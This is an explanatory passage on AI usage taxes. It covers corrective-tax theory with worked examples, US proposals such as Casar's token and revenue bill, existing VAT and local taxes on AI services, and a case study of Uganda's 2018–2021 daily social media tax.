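# Taxes and fees on the use of AI: do they reduce harm, push users elsewhere or mainly raise money?

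## How a tax on use could change risk

A usage tax is a tax or compulsory fee that rises with how much of a service people use, whoever formally pays it. Petrol duty is one example. A usage tax on artificial intelligence (AI) would add to the price of a subscription, a prompt or a token. Tokens are the units of text, each about three-quarters of an English word, by which AI companies bill the use of language models. Economists and lawmakers proposed several such taxes in 2025 and 2026, for reasons that sometimes conflict. Some hope to make harmful uses of AI more expensive, while others mainly want to raise money, often for workers who may lose their jobs to AI.

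The effect of a usage tax depends on how people respond to the higher price. Some may use AI less, and others may switch to an untaxed model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Many will pay the tax, which raises revenue but leaves the harm about the same. Some people who cannot afford the new price will lose a useful service. Most of the evidence on these responses comes from taxes on other things, such as social media, mobile data, sugary drinks, tobacco and online gambling.

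### How people pay for AI, and where a tax could fall

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and a little over 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one for every twelve users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). That total includes business subscriptions, so the share of users who pay out of their own pocket is lower still. The rest use the free tier, which usually has limits. Advertising helps to pay for it. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI lists advertising as a source of income alongside consumer subscriptions, plans for large organisations and "usage-based APIs". An API lets a developer's own software send requests to the model, and the developer pays by the token.

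Subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee. ChatGPT's Plus plan costs $20 a month (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*), and in September 2026 OpenAI added a plan at $500 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, Fortune).

A 10% tax on sales of AI services would affect each of these arrangements differently. A developer who pays by the token would face a higher price per token and so have a reason to use fewer. A Plus subscriber would pay $22 a month instead of $20, but extra messages would still be free, so the tax would give them a reason to cancel and little reason to write less. Users on the free tier would pay no tax.

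Because a percentage tax takes a share of the price, it would collect nothing on free messages. A specific tax, which charges a fixed sum per unit, such as a number of cents per million tokens, would apply to them too. But the company would owe the tax, and free users would notice it only if the company responded with tighter limits, more advertising or a weaker model.

The point in the supply chain where the government collects the tax also matters. A token tax is charged per token or as a percentage of what the tokens cost. *Position* (2026), which argues for such taxes, defines one as "a usage-based surcharge applied to model tokens at the point of sale", with the revenue going to the country where customers use the tokens, wherever the servers are. Governments could instead collect at an earlier stage. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists options for this, which are to tax the electricity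 that data centers use, the carbon that AI development and deployment emit, or the number of computing operations each company runs. A company facing these higher costs could spread them over all its users. None of these taxes depends on whether a subscriber is writing malware or translating a letter.

### Four kinds of harm

When people use AI for crime and abuse, such as fraud, malicious code and fake sexual images of real people, a few users do serious damage to others who never agreed to the risk. Low-quality output such as spam, fake reviews and machine-written articles does harm through its volume, since a single item does almost no damage. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe false or unreliable content as cheap to produce, while users, platforms and public institutions bear the cost of checking and correcting it.

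Compulsive use of AI mainly harms the user, who may spend hours a day with a chatbot and wish they didn't. Faivre and Cen leave it off their list of harms, which runs from local water prices to global catastrophe. That makes sense, since their subject is harm to third parties. Taxes on cigarettes and gambling are justified partly by the argument that buyers underestimate the harm they do to themselves, and a tax on compulsive AI use would need the same argument.

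AI can cause economic harm without being misused. A company that replaces a clerk with software may be acting lawfully and sensibly, but the clerk still loses a wage. The government also loses revenue, because employers and employees pay payroll tax on wages and nobody pays it on a model's output. People worried about these losses may or may not want a tax to slow AI down, but they want it mainly to raise revenue.

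How far AI will shrink the tax base is disputed. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 piece by Gordon and Patel for the Tax Policy Center, a US research group, draws on a working paper in which the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modelled the US budget under several assumptions about AI. AI improved the budget in every scenario, including one in which automation displaces millions of workers. It lowered projected federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of national income, against an official projection of 175%. The debt fell furthest when income moved from workers to owners of capital, even though the tax system takes only a modest part of what those owners earn. A government could therefore face a serious problem with displaced workers even if its budget did not shrink, and a tax that made sense for the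 budget might do little for those workers unless the law directed the money to them.

### Corrective taxes, elasticity and pass-through

The case for taxing harm goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when prices leave out harm to others. A corrective tax is meant to make buyers take account of that harm. Ideally, it equals the harm done by one more unit. If every prompt did one cent of damage to strangers, a one-cent tax would lead people to drop prompts worth less to them than their full cost and keep the rest.

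How much a tax changes use depends on price elasticity and pass-through. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity used when the price changes by one percent. It is normally negative, but economists often drop the minus sign. A 10% rise in price cuts use by 2% if the elasticity is 0.2 and by 20% if it is 2. Pass-through is the share of a tax that reaches the buyer as a higher price. If the government takes ten cents on a $1 purchase and the seller raises the price by five cents, pass-through is 50%, and the other half comes out of the seller's profit. An AI company competing for customers might absorb much of a tax for a while, which would give its users little reason to change their behavior.

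A corrective tax on companies reduces a harmful activity by raising the price customers pay. As Faivre and Cen note, the common objection that customers will end up paying the tax is therefore mostly a misunderstanding. The objection is fair when a tax is meant only to raise money from rich firms.

### One rate for harmless and harmful users

Pigou's rule is simple when every unit does the same damage. Tokens do not. The same thousand tokens may hold a recipe or a phishing email, and the tax is the same on both. The economist Peter Diamond worked out the best that a single rate can do in such a case. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, had crowded facilities such as roads in mind, where some users impose much larger costs than others and everybody pays the same price. The best surcharge is an average of the harm per unit, with each group weighted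 by how strongly its use responds to price:

t* = Σ(h_i·D_i′) / Σ D_i′

Here t* is the best uniform tax per unit, h_i is the harm to others from each unit group i uses, D_i′ is the change in that group's use when the price rises slightly, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, works through the algebra behind the formula in notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the tax rises slightly, each group gives up a few units. Each unit given up spares other people h_i of harm, but society also loses a benefit equal to t, because the user valued that unit at the price plus the tax and producing it cost only the price. The tax is right when the total harm spared equals the total benefit lost. Units that people would use whatever the price don't affect this balance, so the formula weights each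 group's harm by how much its use responds to the tax, not by how much it uses. A tax therefore does little good if it mainly drives off people who were doing no harm.

In an example with invented numbers, use costs $1 a unit, and of every 100 units, 99 are harmless and one does $10 of harm. If both groups cut back by the same percentage when the price rises, their weights are 99 and 1, and the best tax is (99 × $0 + 1 × $10) / 100, which is ten cents, or 10% of the price. If the harmful users respond only a fifth as strongly, perhaps because they gain far more from a fraud than they spend on tokens, their weight drops to 0.2 and the best tax to 2%. If they respond five times as strongly, as a spammer with thin margins might, their weight rises to 5 and the best tax is $50 / 104, or 48%.

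The average harm per unit is ten cents in all three cases, which differ only in how users respond to the tax. Those responses change the best tax from almost nothing to nearly half the price. Estimating what these taxes would achieve requires three more assumptions: harmless users have an elasticity of 0.2, demand curves are straight lines, and buyers bear the whole tax.

| How strongly harmful users respond, compared with harmless users | Best uniform tax | Harm prevented, out of $10 | Harmless units lost, out of 99 | Revenue |
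|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as strongly | 2% | under 1 cent | 0.4 | $2 |
| Equally | 10% | 20 cents | 2 | $9.80 |
| Five times as strongly | 48% | $4.81 | 9.5 | $43 |

Even the best uniform tax leaves most of the harm in place. If all uses respond equally to the tax, it prevents 20 cents of damage out of $10, whereas a company that could reliably identify and refuse the one harmful unit would prevent all $10. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) found a similar limit for gasoline taxes on vehicle pollution, where both the harm and the response to price vary. The best uniform tax removed less than a third of the loss that the pollution causes.

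A tax may push harmful use to an untaxed substitute, a possibility left out of the discussion so far. An untaxed substitute is a product that does a similar job and escapes the tax, legally or not. For AI, the obvious one is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the account, but nobody can do this when someone runs the model at home.

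Suppose that 80% of the deterred harmful use moves to such a model and does 1.5 times the harm there. Each deterred unit then removes $10 of harm from the taxed service but adds, on average, 0.8 × $15 = $12 elsewhere, so total harm rises by $2. The harm per deterred unit in the formula becomes minus $2, and the best tax falls to minus 2% if all users respond equally. If harmful users respond five times as strongly, the case that previously justified a 48% tax, the best tax is minus 9.6%. A 48% tax would then raise total harm from $10 to about $10.96.

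The result depends on how much of the deterred use moves elsewhere and how harmful it is there. If use were equally harmful in both places, an 80% shift would cut the best tax from 10% to 2% but could not make it negative. If use were 1.5 times as harmful elsewhere, the best tax would become negative once more than two-thirds of the deterred use moved. Nobody knows these figures for AI with any confidence. Moving also takes effort, since a person must find the model, install it and find a computer able to run it.

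Diamond's paper also contains a case in which the best surcharge can be zero for a different reason, even though people harm each other. In Struyven's version, one driver is put off by the toll and another by traffic. The toll keeps the first driver off the road, the emptier road attracts the second, and the second's extra driving makes the first worse off. In both cases, the result depends on whose use replaces the use that the tax removes, or on where the removed use goes.

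### Deterrence and revenue

A tax that strongly deters use raises little money, because the people it deters do not pay it. For example, a 10% tax on a product that sells 100 units at $1 each raises $9.80 if elasticity is 0.2, because use falls to 98 units. If elasticity is 5, use falls to 50 units and the tax raises $5. Gordon and Patel apply this to AI and conclude that cutting use and raising money "pull in opposite directions". A tax heavy enough to cut AI use sharply gives up revenue and some of the growth that AI might bring. If a tax raises a lot of money, that is probably because people still use AI about as much as before.

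Gordon and Patel find the same conflict in each of the main proposals. A tax on the computing power used in training discourages the work that improves models, and it raises less money as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and it raises the prices of things businesses use AI to make. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage use, but governments find such profits hard to identify, and the tax might not raise money for years. Gordon and Patel expect none of these taxes to change the path of the national debt. They warn of a "fiscal illusion" in which a narrow AI tax seems to have solved a problem that only broader taxes on income from capital can solve.

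Their point is strongest for AI use taken as a whole. It weakens when harmful and harmless users respond differently to the tax, as in the last row of the table, where harmful use falls by almost half and the government still collects $43. All but about 25 cents of that comes from people who did no harm, which may be acceptable if the money is well spent, but may not be if many of them are poor. The opposite mix, in which determined criminals pay the tax as a business expense and ordinary users give up, is worse in every respect. Data on how AI users respond to price is needed to tell which mix is closer to reality, and some early measurements exist.

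### Matching the tax to the harm

If a single rate on use is too blunt, a government might choose a different tax for each harm. Faivre and Cen, of Carnegie Mellon University, develop this idea more fully than Gordon and Patel do, separating three purposes: to correct behaviour by pricing it, to move money towards the people who bear AI's costs, and to pay for oversight, as fees on US tobacco companies help to pay for tobacco regulation. The case for a tax as a correction is stronger the more directly it falls on the harmful activity, while a tax based more closely on profits or revenues is easier to justify as a source of money for compensation or oversight.

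They give conditions for where to charge the tax. A tax near the user is more natural when harm grows with use, demand responds to price, and users can turn to less harmful alternatives. A tax or other control further up the chain suits harms that come from production itself or that nobody can undo, and their example is the unrestricted release of a powerful model without safeguards. The worked example fails the condition about alternatives, because the users who leave end up somewhere worse. Faivre and Cen state this condition more generally, saying that substitution helps only if it lowers harm overall and does not just move it outside the tax.

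They use this reasoning to match taxes to particular harms. For the strain that data centers put on local water and power, they consider a charge on each gallon or kilowatt-hour, which meters already record. To replace lost payroll tax, they turn to a tax on profits above some threshold or on companies' purchases of AI services, because the natural replacement, a payroll tax on AI, would require a figure for an AI system's pay, which nobody can give. For the dangers of very large models, including biological and catastrophic ones, they suggest taxes on excess profits, but concede that these do not separate good uses from bad or price any particular harm. They would rather not tax some harms at all, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because putting a price on them suggests that a company may cause as much harm as it can afford.

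They acknowledge ways around a tax on use. A charge on API calls doesn't cover model training and gives large firms a reason to build their own AI. A charge on rented computing power gives them a reason to build their own data centers, unless it also covers firms' use of their own computing power. They mention open-weight models as a possible exemption from a tax aimed at harms caused by the pursuit of profit. If a tax meant to deter crime had the same exemption, people using AI for crime would have a legal, untaxed substitute.

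Faivre and Cen have no data on how users respond, and they decline to recommend any one design. Still, their reasoning suggests that a usage tax would suit some harms better than others. It supports a token tax most clearly for large volumes of low-quality output, because that damage grows with the number of tokens. Token counts are a poor measure of harm from crime, since one well-made attack may use fewer tokens than a student's essay. A tax against compulsive use would need to make users pay for each additional hour, which a flat subscription prevents. For lost jobs and lost payroll tax, profits look like a better tax base. Gordon and Patel also think so, though they would tax income from capital generally rather than single out AI.

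The size of these effects has to be measured, and three questions apply to every usage tax that governments have tried. The first is whether harmful use fell, not just use in general. A drop in sales can't settle this, because the people who stopped buying may have been doing no harm. The second is where users went, and whether it was safer or more dangerous there. The third is who paid the tax, and who stopped because they couldn't afford it.

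## Proposals to tax AI use, and taxes that already apply

Most of the debate about taxing AI use has taken place in the United States. The four best-known proposals there differ in what they would tax, who would pay and what the money would be for.

### Four American proposals

In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested that the federal government could take 3% of the revenue that companies earn from the use of their models and have it "redistributed in some way", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Anthropic would have to pay such a tax, and Amodei conceded that the idea was against his own economic interest. He made the suggestion in an interview, without a detailed plan, and left open who would receive the money. In January 2026 he wrote that the "extreme levels of inequality" he expects from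 AI justify a stronger tax policy on moral grounds, according to Fulton (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* (April 2026), by Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges. AI companies would collect it from customers, and DuckDuckGo, which buys AI services, would be willing to pay it. The law would reserve the money for displaced workers, and Congress would decide later how to spend it, since nobody yet knows which industries will lose jobs or when.

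Weinberg chose 10% because employers pay roughly that share of wages in payroll tax. But the surcharge would raise much less than the payroll tax if the tokens cost much less than the worker's wages. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, which costs the employer $66,000 with payroll tax, and a model can do the job for $5,000 of tokens. If the employer replaced the worker, the government would lose $6,000 in payroll tax and gain $500 from the surcharge. The employer would save $60,500, compared with $61,000 without the surcharge, so the surcharge would do little to discourage the replacement.

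In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed taxing commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens and exempting open-source models and models running on people's own devices, according to Digital Today. He was mainly concerned about the strain data centers put on the power grid, and he expected the tax to push companies to use fewer tokens, for instance by storing and reusing earlier results. He also forecast that it would raise about $10 billion a year at first, which could be used to reduce the federal debt or help workers. Raising that much would take 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year, even at the full 50 cents.

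Only one of the four plans is in the form of a bill, and it comes from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. His first version, set out in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar 2026), would have been based on both tokens and the computing power behind them, with a higher rate for big corporations than for individuals. The bill he introduced on 6 August 2026, H.R. 10044, replaces computing power with revenue. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, a company would pay whichever is larger each year: 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes, or 3% of what it earns from AI services and from certain deals with related companies. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar told the New York Times that this stops companies from escaping the tax by changing the definition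 of a token.

At those rates the token sum is larger only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A company that sells all its tokens at the market price would therefore pay 3% of revenue, which is Amodei's figure. The token sum could be larger for a company that gives away many tokens. The tax would reach the free tier, which an ordinary percentage tax misses, if the final wording covers every token processed, but not if it covers only tokens sold, as the description in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, suggests.

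The starting rates would apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or lower, and would increase if unemployment went higher. Companies that develop large models, modify them or sell access to them would pay, with exemptions for some research and non-profit uses. For an open-weight model, the company that deploys it would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. The tax authorities would then have to establish why a company installed a model, which is much harder than reading an invoice. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to create full-time jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

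The House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to two committees. The bill had three cosponsors by 20 August, and PRIA lists no vote on it. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Casar would probably have to introduce it again.

None of the four proposals is aimed at fraud, spam or compulsive use. Amodei's levy is a way to share out money. Weinberg and Casar mainly want to pay for help to displaced workers, though both also hope to make replacing workers less attractive, and Casar calls slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug". Even with a price elasticity of 1, though, Casar's 3% tax would reduce use by only about 3%. Only Cuban's proposal is mainly meant to change behaviour, specifically how much electricity AI companies use.

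Other lawmakers would tax AI's supply chain. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on the receipts of data center operators, and Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity large data centers use. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, is the longest list of possible taxes. Ten of the 34 would fall on data centers and ten on AI companies and their products, including a token tax and an AI revenue tax. The rest cover chips, data, employers who automate, and income and wealth in general.

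Ramzanali does not pick a favourite in that paper, but has spoken in support of Casar's bill. According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which helps explain why so many proposals are based on revenue or tokens. The paper also lists $75 billion in federal tax breaks that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received in 2025, seven and a half times what Cuban expects a token tax to raise. Ending such breaks may be a simpler first step, though not all of that money was for AI. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that generally opposes new taxes, also wants to start by ending the industry's subsidies, Leddy reports.

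### A percentage or a fixed sum

In August 2026 OpenAI charged 20 cents per million input tokens (the text a customer sends to the model) for GPT-5.6 Luna and $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows what a customer would pay under each kind of tax if the seller passed on the full tax.

| Tax | Luna, per million input tokens | Sol, per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| 3% (Amodei, and Casar's starting rate on revenue) | $0.206 | $4.12 |
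| 10% (Weinberg) | $0.22 | $4.40 |
| 50 cents per million tokens (Cuban's upper limit) | $0.70 | $4.50 |

Cuban's tax is a fixed sum, so it adds 250% to the price of Luna and 12.5% to the price of Sol. Sol would cost about six times as much as Luna under his tax, compared with 20 times under either percentage tax. Companies generally charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, so Cuban's tax would add a smaller percentage to the price of written text.

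A fixed tax per token therefore falls most heavily on people who buy cheap text in bulk, so it is better suited than a percentage tax to reducing spam and machine-written filler. But it falls just as heavily on a library that uses a cheap model to translate its catalogue. Spammers could also easily avoid the tax by using open-source models, which Cuban's proposal would exempt.

Token prices also change quickly. David Friedman, whose reply to Cuban is summarised in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), put the fall at roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. Another such fall would take Sol's input price from $4 to two cents, and a 50-cent tax would then be 25 times the price. If Congress instead lowered the tax in step with prices, the revenue would collapse. The newsletter also reports that prices were rising by May 2026, so a legislature could not count on the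 burden shifting in one direction. A percentage tax would stay in proportion to prices, but its revenue would still depend on how much customers spend. Raising Cuban's $10 billion would require $333 billion of taxed sales at 3%, or $100 billion at 10%.

Fees quoted per token are also easy to misjudge. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan who was running for the US Senate, proposed a fee on companies' AI use that the newsletter describes as a fraction of a cent per token. A fee of a hundredth of a cent per token would come to $100 per million tokens, 25 times the price of Sol. Cuban's upper limit is 50 cents per million tokens.

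### Why some economists would spare businesses

Weinberg and Casar want their taxes to reach companies that use AI in place of staff. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, have a similar worry, that very capable AI could erode the two main things governments tax, wages and consumption. But they would tax consumption as long as people are still the main consumers. Taxing AI systems as capital would matter more later, if those systems came to use much of what the economy produces. In an article for Brookings, a research institution in Washington, they accept a tax on final users' AI tokens and would exempt sales between businesses.

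Their reason is that a tax on something businesses use in production changes how they produce. Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of tokens or with $105 of older software. Without a tax, it chooses the tokens. A 10% tax raises their cost to $110, so the insurer goes back to the older software. The same work now uses $5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. If the tax fell on the insurance policy instead, the insurer would keep the cheaper method and the government would collect revenue.

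Taxes on business purchases also compound. Suppose a software firm buys $100 of tokens, adds $100 of its own work and sells the result to a bank, with a 10% tax on each sale. The firm pays $110 for the tokens and charges the bank $210, which the second tax raises to $231. The tax comes to $31 on $200 of work, or 15.5%. A bank large enough to build everything itself would owe nothing. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, raises the same objection to taxing chips and data centers, since those taxes increase costs before anyone has produced a final good.

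The argument depends on the assumption that business use does no harm to anyone outside the sale. A tax on harmful use can be worth some distortion, so the case for a tax depends largely on whether a layoff counts as a harm that the employer should pay for. The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, called a tax on computing power a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", as quoted in Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Albrecht agrees that such a tax would slow automation but sees no reason to want that. In the TaxProf Blog interview, Casar argues that AI use will grow along with unemployment, so a tax on it would bring in money when workers need help, whereas corporate profits may be unrelated to AI.

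### Collecting the tax through cloud companies

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez, of the University of Oxford, describe how a government might collect a token tax that spares businesses. The AI company would owe a percentage of what it bills for tokens. A chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt, as would AI companies with revenue below some threshold. They also propose different rates for different families of models, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one model or language than in another.

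They would make the cloud company, which rents out the computers that run the model, responsible for working out the tax. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of job. They would check the AI company's token count in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. The idea comes from norm taxes of the kind Norway uses to stop oil companies from under-reporting.
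3. If that fails too, the AI company must show auditors how the model produced its output.

The first two stages depend on methods that researchers have not yet developed, as Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge. An AI company can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, secretly use a cheaper model than the one it charges for, or generate extra "reasoning" tokens that outsiders never see. For now only the third stage would work, and it is the hardest to write into law because companies treat the inner workings of their models as trade secrets.

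A percentage tax may not need all this. To collect 10% of a bill, a tax office needs only the total on the invoice, as with any sales tax. A tax like Cuban's does need token counts. They would also matter for this design, because most of the people it would tax aren't billed by the token. Households pay a flat subscription or nothing, while many of the customers who buy by the token are businesses, which would be exempt. The government would need a rule for deciding how much of a $20 subscription is the cost of tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez also argue for a tax on the grounds that AI will replace workers and the payroll tax they bring in. The exemption fits awkwardly with that argument, because an employer that replaced its staff with AI would owe nothing on the tokens it used.

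They do not solve the problem of a company running an open-weight model on its own machines, where no cloud company measures the use. They suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on monitoring built into the chips. Their proposal exempts internal work anyway, so the gap matters more for companies that use such models to serve the public, and for any tax that covers business use, as Casar's does. A register of advanced chips would not help with a person who runs a small model on a laptop.

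### Taxes that AI services already carry

Many governments already tax AI services under laws written for other purchases. The most widespread of these taxes is value-added tax (VAT), which sellers charge at every stage of production. Businesses can usually reclaim the VAT they pay, so the cost falls on the final customer, much as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Standard rates in the European Union range from 17% in Luxembourg to 27% in Hungary, and a foreign company selling digital subscriptions to consumers must charge the rate of the customer's country. A consumer in Germany who subscribes to a chatbot already pays 19%, nearly twice Weinberg's surcharge.

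We can learn little from that VAT about what a token tax would do, because it also applies to most other things people buy, so it doesn't make a chatbot more expensive relative to a film or a new coat. It raises the price of a paid subscription relative to the free tier or a model running at home, but no country has an obvious group of similar people who pay no VAT to compare against.

Some tax specialists think VAT is enough. Bray, of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, told Bloomberg Government (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*) that a separate AI tax would be regressive and customers would end up paying it. Bray would rather extend VAT to digital services it does not yet cover. Lockwood was more open to a token tax.

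The United States has no VAT, and its states and cities decide whether to tax software. Chicago's tax on leases also covers paying to use software on someone else's computers, which describes an AI subscription. The rate rose from 9% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and 15% in 2026, five times the levy that Amodei suggested. Maryland has charged 3% on data and information technology services since July 2025, and officials expected it to raise about $500 million a year.

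Maryland's tax falls largely on businesses, which cannot reclaim it, so it is the kind of tax on production that Korinek and Lockwood advise against. Neither tax is a good test of how AI users respond to price, because both also cover ordinary software. Total receipts therefore do not measure changes in AI use, and a customer who swaps an AI service for other cloud software still pays the tax.

### Objections and replies

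A common complaint is that tokens are a poor measure of value. As Friedman points out, a million tokens might be spam or a careful legal analysis. The number of tokens also depends on the language. Mandarin takes two to three times as many as English, and some languages with little online text take 10 to 15 times as many, so under a flat charge their speakers would pay more tax for the same message. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose separate rates for each language, which somebody would have to calculate and update. They still prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations. If engineers halve the computing a model needs to write the same text, a tax on operations brings in half as much, while a fixed tax per token brings in the same. But their own tax is a percentage of the bill, so its revenue would also fall if the company passed its savings on to customers.

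The most common objection is that customers will go elsewhere. Digital Today reported that Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called Cuban's plan a tax on American companies that would make foreign models more attractive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Fulton that if the government taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere", and named China. The usual reply is to tax AI where the customer is, as VAT does, so that a Chinese and an American company selling to the same person charge the same tax. That works for a foreign company that registers and pays, but less well when a business buys directly from a seller with no presence in the country, and not at all for models that people download. Casar instead answers that he does not want Chinese and American workers both to lose a "race to the bottom".

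How many customers would leave depends on the size of the tax. A 3% price increase alone seems unlikely to persuade a company to change supplier and rebuild its software. A tax that more than triples the price of the cheapest models seems more likely to do so, especially since firms are already steering staff towards cheaper models to control costs (Fortune, 2026).

Luckey also warned that the government would have to build a system to track all use of AI. This concern is reasonable, since the plan in *Position* would require cloud companies to log usage by the token, though with privacy protections, and might lead to a register of powerful chips. A sales tax on subscriptions would need neither. Countries that mostly buy AI from abroad also risk retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs when European governments taxed the revenue of large digital companies, and it might do the same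 over a tax on tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a group of countries, such as the European Union, would be harder to pressure than a single country.

Critics also expect a tax to discourage experiments. According to The AI Daily Brief, companies are already limiting AI to uses with a known return, and a token tax would make them more cautious. Unlike smaller firms, large ones could negotiate discounts or run their own models. The exemption in *Position* is for small sellers of AI, so a start-up that buys tokens from a large company would still face the higher price unless business use were exempt altogether. Irwin, Wu and Barez also suggest waiting until AI is producing exceptional growth or profits before charging the tax.

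Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax companies from the start, at low initial rates of 2% and 3%. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in his office's announcement, argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong and will be badly needed if they are right. But companies would bear some cost either way. Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, told Fulton that widespread trouble for entry-level workers, or strong profits at AI companies, could prompt lawmakers to act. Weinberg would start collecting before then, because help for displaced workers will cost money and the leading AI companies already earn billions.

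## Uganda's daily tax on social media, 2018 to 2021

The American proposals have not taken effect, and the sales taxes already charged on AI services cover too many other things to show how people respond to a charge. Uganda's daily tax on social media is a more direct test. From 1 July 2018 to 30 June 2021, Uganda charged people 200 shillings, about five US cents, for each day they used any of more than 50 apps and websites, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. Officials called it the OTT tax, after "over-the-top" services, which are apps that run over the internet connection a telecom company sells. Before the tax, people paid for data but not for the apps.

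### How the tax worked

Telecom companies collected the tax through mobile money, which people keep in an account tied to their phone number. One payment unlocked every taxed app for the day. Customers could also pay 1,400 shillings for a week or 6,000 for a month, according to Kirabo (2019) in *URA nets only 49 bn in OTT, blames use of VPN*, so paying ahead saved nothing. Most companies blocked the apps until a customer paid. Some smaller ones raised the price of data instead, as Xynou, Evdokimov and Filastò (2018) report in *Uganda's Social Media Tax through the lens of network measurements*.

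The tax was a flat 200 shillings a day, so a person who sent one WhatsApp message paid 200 shillings for it, while a person who sent a hundred paid two shillings for each. This gave people a reason to skip days or give up social media altogether, but no reason to post less on a day they had paid for.

The tax of five cents a day came to about $18 a year. Global Voices' *Access denied* (2018) calculated that this was 3% of the average Ugandan income of $604. *Taxing dissent* (Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) put it at 1%, because it compared a price in ordinary dollars with an income figure adjusted for Uganda's lower prices. The 3% figure is the fairer comparison. An American paying the same share of income would owe about $5 a day.

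The tax was also large compared with what Ugandans spent on their phones. The average customer spent 10,500 shillings a month on calls, texts, data and access taxes, writes Mwesigwa (2021) for CIPESA, a Ugandan group that works on internet policy. Paying the tax every day for a month cost more than half that amount. Mwesigwa says the tax raised the cost of getting online for the poorest people by 10%, while Xynou and colleagues say 30%, though both cite the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a campaign group. Pollicy, a Ugandan civic technology group, found that the tax was almost twice as heavy for women as for men, relative to their wages.

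### Gossip and revenue

President Yoweri Museveni ordered the tax. He argued that it would cut the time Ugandans spend gossiping on social media and raise money, according to Ocaido (2020) in *URA Wants OTT Deducted from Mobile Data Charges*. Mwesigwa describes it as a sin tax, meant to make social media users pay for the consequences of their "opinions, prejudices [and] insults". Museveni also wanted to stop money leaving the country and to raise taxes as a share of national income. The finance ministry projected that the tax could bring in up to 486 billion shillings a year, about $130 million, by 2022.

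Many Ugandans suspected a third reason for the tax, which was to suppress criticism of the government. The government had ordered telecom companies to block social media around the 2016 election and again during Museveni's inauguration, and the police had arrested people for what they posted. Robert Kyagulanyi, a pop star and opposition politician known as Bobi Wine, was using social media to reach young voters before the 2021 election. Some of what Museveni called gossip was criticism of the government, which most people outside the government would not count as a harm. The tax can still be judged by its own aim, because researchers measured whether political talk on Twitter went down.

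### Blocking the apps, and getting round the block

Xynou, Evdokimov and Filastò work for the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which makes free software for testing which websites a network blocks. They ran it in Uganda from July to October 2018 with DefendDefenders, a human rights organisation, and compared connections with the tax paid to connections with the tax unpaid. Ugandan telecom companies show no notice when they block a page, so an ordinary fault can look like a block. The researchers therefore counted only failures that happened repeatedly on the same network.

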